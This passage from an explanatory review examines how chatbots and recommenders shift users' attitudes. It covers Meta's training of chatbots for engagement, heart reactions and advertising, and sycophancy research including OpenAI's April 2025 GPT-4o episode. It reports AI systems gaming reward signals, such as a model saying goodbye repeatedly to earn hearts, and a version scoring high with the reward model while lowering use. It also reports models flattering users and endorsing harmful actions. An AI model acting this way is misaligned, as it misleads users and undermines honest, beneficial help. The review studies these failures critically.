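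A chatbot instructed to persuade had a longer-lasting effect in a smaller experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight scenarios were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who has performed poorly. After rating each scenario, participants chatted with an AI for five minutes. Four of the chats were about the scenario they had just rated, and the other four about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

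In the chats about scenarios, the AI argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 when 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again 14 to 16 days later. When it argued for severity, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 at the follow-up, though the AI had argued for severity with only 26 of those 47 people. Ratings hardly changed after neutral chats. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

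Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say only that the effect lasted. Part of the effect could also have another explanation, because someone who gives an unusually high rating once tends to give a lower one next time, and the AI always argued for a change in that direction. The neutral chats alone don't rule this out, since high and low ratings cancel out in their average, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did. It would still be useful to compare these results with those of people who discuss the scenario with a chatbot that doesn't take sides, because five minutes of thinking about a scenario might change a rating by itself.

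The title refers to moral values, but participants rated particular scenarios, so the results concern attitudes. The persuasion had no consistent effect even on how severely people wanted to punish the same wrongdoers. Such a narrow effect is easier to reconcile with the rapid fading that Rahman and colleagues observed. Participants in Hong Kong returned to the same scenarios they had discussed, and could remember an argument or their own last answer. The Americans faced a new dilemma and answered general questions about their goals, so little from the earlier conversation applied.

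### From people to a model and back to people

All of these experiments start with an AI supplied by the researchers or a company. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also let people's answers shape the AI. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. Another 50 people then judged each set themselves, saw the network's classification and could change their answer.

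To see whether this happens without AI, they also ran a chain made up only of people. The middle group studied the first group's answers, as the network had done, and then judged new faces. The last group saw the middle group's answers.

| Share of "more sad" answers (correct share: 50%) | Chain with a neural network | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% | 53% (the same group) |
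| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65% | 55% |
| Last group, before seeing anyone's answers | 50% | 51% |
| Last group, average while seeing answers | 56% | 51% |

In the chain with the network, the last group started close to 50% and reached 61% in its final block of trials. These figures count only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer to the same faces, so the participants had learned to judge faces differently rather than just copying the network.

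The network exaggerated the first group's bias of three percentage points because the group's answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, so the network partly defaulted to the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot retrained it on different sets of answers, each with 53% "more sad". When the answers were otherwise correct, the network's bias stayed at three points. When they were random, it classified every set of faces as more sad, just as the model in Taori and Hashimoto's example labels every health worker a nurse when the photos contain no useful information.

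The network's larger bias only partly explains why people followed it. When people in the last group disagreed with the network, they changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 11% when they disagreed with another person. In two further versions, Glickman and Sharot misled people about the source of the answers. Those who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55% by the end, as did those who saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. Believing that the answers came from an AI therefore added to the effect, and could create some of it even when the answers were human.

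The same kind of learning can also improve judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two measured effects were equally large.

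A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator that produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photos of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before looking at such images and 38% of the time afterwards. There was no increase among people who looked at abstract patterns instead. As with the dots, the direction of the effect depends on the AI's output. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, GPT-3.5 descriptions that reinforced stereotypes made people's judgements of men and women more stereotyped, while descriptions that challenged stereotypes reversed the bias.

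The experiment with faces comes closest to a full loop, because it used people's data to change a model whose output then changed people. However, Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the last group's answers. A second round would have started from a larger human bias than the original 53%, but it is unknown how much the bias would have changed next or whether it would have levelled off. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. Judgements about the mood of faces shown for half a second are also much easier to influence than opinions held for years.

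### Feed experiments on social media

Short laboratory sessions have measurable effects, but the best-known field experiments on the recommenders people use every day did not find large ones. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them less active, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, review related experiments on these platforms that found no effect from changing how much people saw from sources on their own political side.

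These results are strong evidence that what people see can change a lot without changing what they think. But the participants had already used the ranked feed, and any effect it had on them might have persisted after they stopped using it. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested switching both to and from the ranked feed on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement.

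Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no detectable effect. Party identification and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either group.

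The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see posts from them. This could also explain why Meta's users didn't change, though it doesn't show that Meta's algorithms had influenced them earlier. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed, as a quarter of the participants had, may respond differently to ranking. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out unmeasured differences.

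In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues studied 1,256 users of X who installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the opposing political party or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Afterwards, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale of 0 to 100 than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but these effects were no longer detectable in a survey the day after the experiment.

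The two experiments on X differ in whether the change in users came with a measurable change in their recorded behaviour. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, users' opinions changed and they also followed new accounts, which the platform records and uses to select posts. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people's feelings changed, but their likes, reposts and time on the site did not change measurably. A recommender retrained on those signals would have picked up little of the change in feelings, so the feedback loop could have stopped there. Neither experiment examined a model retrained on the resulting data, and neither involved a chatbot.

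### When a shift becomes a lasting attitude or a changed value

To show that a change in attitude lasts, researchers need to measure the attitude again well after the person last used the AI. Teng and colleagues did this at two weeks. The autocomplete experiments had no such follow-up, so the half-point shift they found could be a lasting change of opinion or a passing effect of the arguments people had just read.

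Showing that someone's values have changed requires evidence from more than one situation. If the jobseeker who puts security first takes a riskier job after discussing it with a chatbot, she may only have changed her mind about that employer. If she also moves her savings into shares and lets her insurance lapse, without having discussed either with a chatbot, it is plausible that security now matters less to her. Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing this, using general questions and a new dilemma, and found that the shift had disappeared.

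That result does not rule out slow change through repeated use. Suppose each day's conversation moves a value by an amount s, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated shift survives until the next day. The total then levels off at

s/(1 − ρ)

If each day of AI use shifts an attitude by s = 0.01 standard deviations and half of the accumulated shift survives each day (ρ = 0.5), the total never exceeds 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to notice. If 99% survives (ρ = 0.99), the total approaches a full standard deviation. The long-run outcome therefore depends mostly on ρ, which researchers can estimate only by following people over time. A single-session experiment can measure only s, and would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.01 standard deviations reliably.

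How long a study needs to last depends on how quickly values normally change. According to research that Rahman and colleagues review, a person's ranking of values usually shifts gradually, over years. Faster change may be possible, since one 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen people's concern for others still had a detectable effect four weeks later. But four weeks is short compared with the years over which people use AI systems. A study lasting years would be hard to control, because the people assigned to go without a chatbot would probably use one anyway, or read what others had written with one.

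## Training models to hold users' attention

A developer who trains a chatbot on data from its users has to decide what the training should increase. One option is engagement, the developer's measure of how many people use a product, how often and how much. Engagement is a proxy, a measure that a developer optimises in place of what it really wants. A company can't easily record whether a chatbot has been good for someone, but it can count messages. Two papers by engineers at Meta describe how the company turned users' behaviour into a training target.

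### Learning from heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. Only about 0.1% of its messages receive one, but Meta has enough users to collect them in large numbers. A heart rate ten percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts brings users back, because people who like the chatbot may both send hearts and return.

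Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million chatbot answers, a tenth of which had received a heart reaction from a user, to estimate the probability that an answer would receive one. They checked it against A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score for answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions among users. However, Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, so the correlation is weaker evidence about a chatbot trained to maximise the score.

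They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, both based on paid annotators' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
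| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. By the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Safety declined partly because users seldom give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right.

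The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so training on it could do little to improve accuracy.

The aggressive version also said goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes turn after turn, with messages such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It learned this because users tend to give hearts as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back, but training on them taught the model to end conversations. Engineers call this reward hacking, meaning that training raises a score without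 producing what the score was supposed to measure.

This experiment documents part of the loop. Users' reactions changed the model, and the new model drew more reactions. The experiment provides no evidence that users' tastes changed, because people with unchanged tastes would also give more hearts to a model trained to get them.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

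In each cycle, Meta logs conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and draws a varied sample in which no single character supplies more than 3%. Annotators compare alternative replies and choose the more engaging one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Candidate models then write several replies to each of many user messages, and the highest-scoring replies become examples for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Finally, Meta compares the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, and the version it deploys produces the conversations for the next cycle.

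Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continuation and the thumbs-up, and used them just to help select training examples, because they judged the signals too easy to exploit as direct rewards. For instance, users often gave no thumbs-up after a clarifying question, but gave one at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.

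The main reward came from annotators' preferences rather than raw user signals. Engagement was still the target, because annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were and the A/B tests measured success by how much people used the product.

Training on messages sent to the latest version raised the amount of use by 10.6% more than training the same model on messages sent to earlier versions. But training a chatbot on its past conversations can also strengthen a habit that nothing rewards. In one test, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the earlier turns of the conversations it was continuing.

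The reward models also quickly became less accurate on new choices. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of choices from its latest batch, but only 56% to 58% in later batches, where guessing would give 50%. This drop is more likely to reflect changes in the replies and conversations being judged than changes in the annotators' preferences. A reward model trained on all the batches up to December matched about 74% of both old and new choices, which would be surprising if the annotators' tastes had reversed. In any case, the annotators are not the users whose tastes the feedback loop might alter.

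### Version 12

Nie and colleagues measure engagement by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the test on which a user was active. Depth is total use, such as messages sent, averaged over people who used the product at all. If the average user was active on 2 days out of 7, an 8.8% rise in breadth would bring that to about 2.18 days.

The table gives the A/B results for the eight versions released after the launch. It also gives the reward model's approval, which is how often the model scored each new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt.

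| Version | Breadth | Depth | Approval, user traffic | Approval, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

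Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Version 8 improved only depth, and version 12 only breadth. For each measure, five of the seven gains are large enough to distinguish from chance. Some of the improvement came from new features. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone, about as much as that version's whole gain in breadth.

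Version 12 had the highest reward-model approval on user traffic but the worst depth result. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those annotators have compared. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed version 12 beyond that range, towards replies that scored well without being more engaging. They then set a ceiling of 65% for the reward model's approval, with 60% as the ideal.

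Their own figures support this rule only modestly. They describe versions 13 to 15 as staying within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also did well at 66.5%. The gap between the two approval rates may be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. With only one clear failure, it is hard to be confident in either rule.

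Meta could detect this failure because it measured engagement separately from the reward model's score. Nie and colleagues also report tests of safety, knowledge and instruction-following, but they report no measure of whether the people who chatted more were better off.

### Whether people return to what serves them

The case for training on engagement is that people usually stop using things that don't help them. The jobseeker who asked a chatbot about interviews is unlikely to return if its advice embarrasses her in front of an employer. Engagement also reflects what ordinary users do, whereas annotators follow a company's guidelines and, as Han and colleagues point out, may have different priorities. And when people chat with a fictional character for fun, enjoyment is a large part of why they use the product, so wanting to chat more is some evidence that it is good.

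Training for engagement can also coincide with improvements that users would welcome. Between versions 2 and 8 of Meta's character model, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% in one test. But annotators had also been marking and rewriting such replies, so the drop can't be attributed to training for engagement alone.

The argument fails where people keep using a product for some other reason. The jobseeker may send five messages because the first four answers were incomplete, because she is lonely, or because she finds it hard to stop. A measure of depth counts all of these as success, and would give a better chatbot a lower score for answering her question in one message.

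A seven-day A/B test is good evidence about how a new version affects use during that week. Depth is slightly harder to interpret than breadth because it excludes people who didn't use the product. If a new version attracts many occasional users, average depth can fall even though nobody chats less.

A company learns nothing about wellbeing from such a test unless it measures wellbeing. A questionnaire could pick up quick effects, such as changes in mood, but a week is too short to detect harms that build up over months. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

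Suppose a new version of a model makes 2% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. Average loneliness then rises by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little to detect reliably without hundreds of thousands of participants. A company with millions of users could run a test that large, but it would have to ask every participant about loneliness. It would do better to look at the heaviest users separately.

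### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The same collaboration ran a longer randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

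The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, did consistently worse. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported several advantages for voice over text, but the revised abstract does not.

The earlier version also reports how long people used ChatGPT, which makes the trial a useful test of engagement as a proxy. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those with text. An A/B test that measured time would have favoured the engaging voice by about 40%, yet the trial detected neither a benefit nor a harm. However, two extra minutes a day is a small dose. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all was good or bad for people.

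Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are becoming lonelier may turn to a chatbot more. In the earlier version, Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but this does not account for later events, such as a bereavement or a break-up in the second week. To find out whether heavy use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

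Longer studies have the same problem. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that followed 2,149 adults in four countries for 12 months. A year is a more realistic period than a week, but the participants chose how much to use chatbots, and only 979 completed all four rounds.

### Wanting a chatbot and benefiting from it

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of a Llama model that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and disclosing personal details. They added this pattern to make the model warmer or subtracted it to make the model colder, using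 a multiplier between −1 and +1 to set the strength. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The experiment distinguishes liking, the pleasure people take in something, from wanting, the desire to continue with it. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as when a gambler keeps playing a game they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking with ratings after each conversation, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended and whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future.

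People at first rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the lead had fallen to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and grew to like the colder ones more. The fitted trends imply an average lead of about 10 points over the first five conversations, so a one-week test would have considerably overestimated their lasting appeal. People did not find the relationship-seeking models more helpful at any stage.

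The results for wanting were different. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking models, and the difference grew over the month. Intentions to seek AI companionship were also about 6 points higher. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later, which suggests that the change requires repeated use.

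These differences brought no discernible benefit. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warmer model, but this boost shrank over the weeks. At the end of the month, the groups did not differ detectably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimates are precise enough to make a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. They also show no harm from warmth on average, though people could have spent their time with the chatbot on something else.

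Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. They describe this pattern as a signal of dependency, though it is a statistical profile rather than a clinical diagnosis. The 23% is close to what chance would produce, because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting each rose or fell, and random changes would have put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between models is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern.

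People's greater interest in AI companionship could show up in a developer's data. If they went on to use companion chatbots more, training for engagement could make the next version warmer, which could create further demand. Kirk and colleagues did not retrain a model, so they tested only the effect on people. They also found that moderately warm models were the most appealing and that the warmest put people off. Training on ratings would therefore tend to stop at moderate warmth, unless people's tastes changed as well. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was still slightly below the most appealing level of warmth.

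### How chatbots earn money

How much a company gains from engagement depends on how it makes money. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same amount whether a customer sends ten messages or a thousand, and each message adds to the company's computing costs. The company mainly needs the customer to renew, so it has reason to make the product worth paying for, or hard to give up. Advertising ties income more closely to use, because each conversation is another chance to show an advertisement.

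OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so this was at most about a dollar per user per year. OpenAI also earned revenue from subscriptions, business products and usage-based charges for developers.

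The business has since grown. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that 20,000 advertisers had run campaigns by late August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number at over 100,000 in October. The Information's article also describes advertising as a way to help cover OpenAI's AI costs. It is less clear how well the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies had complained of poor results only days before the August announcement.

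These figures show that OpenAI has a growing financial reason to want people to use ChatGPT more, but they are not evidence that it trains the model to prolong conversations. Meta's engineers, by contrast, have described engagement as their training goal.

Advertising also makes the content of conversations valuable. Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* how OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a user intends from several turns of a chat, then runs an auction to select advertisements. A jobseeker who explains over ten messages that she has an interview on Monday, nothing to wear and little money gives such a system far more information than she would by searching for "interview clothes". A company that sells advertising this way has a reason to want users to confide in its chatbot. Warmth seems to help a little, since participants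 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information with the relationship-seeking models.

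## Flattery and manipulation as ways to win users' approval

A developer can also train a chatbot on approval, meaning thumbs-ups, high ratings and choices of one answer over another. Approval seems a safer target than time spent, because someone who presses thumbs-up is judging the answer. But it is still a proxy for quality, because people can like a bad answer.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant. Suppose our jobseeker shows a chatbot a cover letter that leaves out the one qualification the employer asks for. Calling the letter excellent would be sycophantic, but it wouldn't be if the letter were excellent. Some tests measure sycophancy in factual answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for instance, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user pushes back. Cheng, Lee and colleagues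 (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of users' actions, perspectives and self-image. This is harder to detect because often no fact settles the matter, and because a chatbot can flatter users by contradicting them, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who says they think they did something wrong.

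Manipulation means influencing what a person believes, feels or does by exploiting a weakness in their judgement or keeping relevant facts from them, instead of giving them reasons they can assess. The chatbot would be manipulating the jobseeker if it also talked her out of showing the letter to a friend who would spot the gap. This would keep her pleased with the chatbot, at least until the employer turned her down.

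### How training for approval can reward both

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores, so a chatbot can learn to flatter or manipulate users without anyone intending it. Its average rating rises if its answers improve, but also if users come to want what it already produces or mistake bad answers for good ones.

Average approval can even rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 70% of users approve of a chatbot's plain answers. A flattering version pleases 80% of one group, which makes up 60% of users, but only 40% of the rest, so approval falls to 64%. If the rest then stop using the chatbot, approval rises to 80%, although neither the answers nor anyone's opinion of them has changed.

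Some kinds of sycophancy do increase after training on human feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the reward model, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction is responsible. A small bias in the ratings can be enough. Take a chatbot that sides with mistaken users in 40% of its answers, and suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. In the usual formula for reward models, this gives agreeing answers a lead of 0.2 points. If all agreeing answers have one score and all other answers have another, training that weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model leads to

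odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(g/c)

where g is the lead and c is the weight of the penalty. With g = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the odds rise from 0.67 to 4.9, so the chatbot now sides with mistaken users 83% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a more general result by Shapira and colleagues. Whether training makes a chatbot more or less sycophantic depends on whether agreement and high scores tend to occur together among the starting model's answers. If raters preferred correction, the same training would make the chatbot less sycophantic. But the paper cites an analysis of human preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

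### ChatGPT in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

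OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the second, the update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

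Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the changes could still do harm together. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering draft 0.3 points below an honest one, and two changes each add 0.2 points to the flattering draft. The honest draft still leads by 0.1 points with either change alone, but with both, the flattering draft leads by 0.1 and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The model generally did well on fixed test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because, unlike those that exposed the failure of Meta's version 12, they measured approval, which was one of the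 things training had increased.

The episode is good evidence that ratings can change a widely used model for the worse. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only this signal. The two accounts also leave some doubt about how new the signal was. The earlier one describes thumbs-up ratings as a normal part of training, while the later one describes an additional reward based on them that the update introduced. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all. The episode also doesn't show that users' tastes had changed, since the new version was fully in use for only about three days.

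### How people respond to flattery

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. They classified the responses with an automated judge, which they checked against human raters. They report that, overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For 3,027 general requests for advice, the gap was 48%. This gap appears to be in percentage points, because they measure it as a difference from a human rate of 39%. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human rate.

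They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, choosing only posts where the community had decided the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and called the missing bins unfortunate. A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

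The advice requests are the best evidence that models favour the user, because models could have endorsed either more or fewer actions than people did. On the Reddit posts, a model could err only by endorsing the author's actions, and one that guessed at random would side with the author half the time. The rates for advice and harmful actions also exclude responses that took no clear side, which left only 885 of the 3,027 pieces of advice for the median model.

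Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people would think they were wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower the group with the sycophantic AI scored on a scale from 1 to 7.

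| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
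| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. A warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference to people's judgements. Telling people the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect. People who saw the adviser as more objective were affected more.

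The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and someone who consulted nobody might have ended up anywhere between the two groups. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of those who became more certain may have been right. The experiments also measured people straight after the exchange, so the results cannot show whether anyone was still more convinced the next day or ever made up with the other person.

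Even so, the results together suggest how the loop could form. A user who has quarrelled with her sister might get an answer that takes her side, become surer that she was right, rate the answer highly and return with her next quarrel. If the developer trains on ratings like hers, the next version becomes more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues observed both the increased certainty and the higher ratings, and the GPT-4o episode shows how a model can become more agreeable when ratings are used in training. No experiment has followed the same users through both steps. It is also unknown whether flattery increases people's taste for it or only exploits a taste they already have.

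In July 2026, *Science* published a letter about these findings, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that training on user preferences predictably leads to sycophancy but questions the comparison with humans. In passages quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng points out that people flatter each other too, and warns that less agreeable systems might seem less empathetic and be less widely used.

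Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role an AI plays, and that users often expect one system to be adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They chose judgements from strangers with no stake in the dispute because people often see AI as neutral. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results, but it is not known whether friends' judgements would have been closer to the AI's. Meng's objection matters for the 49% figure, which would shrink if friends agree as readily as chatbots do. It matters little for the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI response with each other, though flattery from a friend could well have the same effect.

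### Ratings of conversations that may harm users

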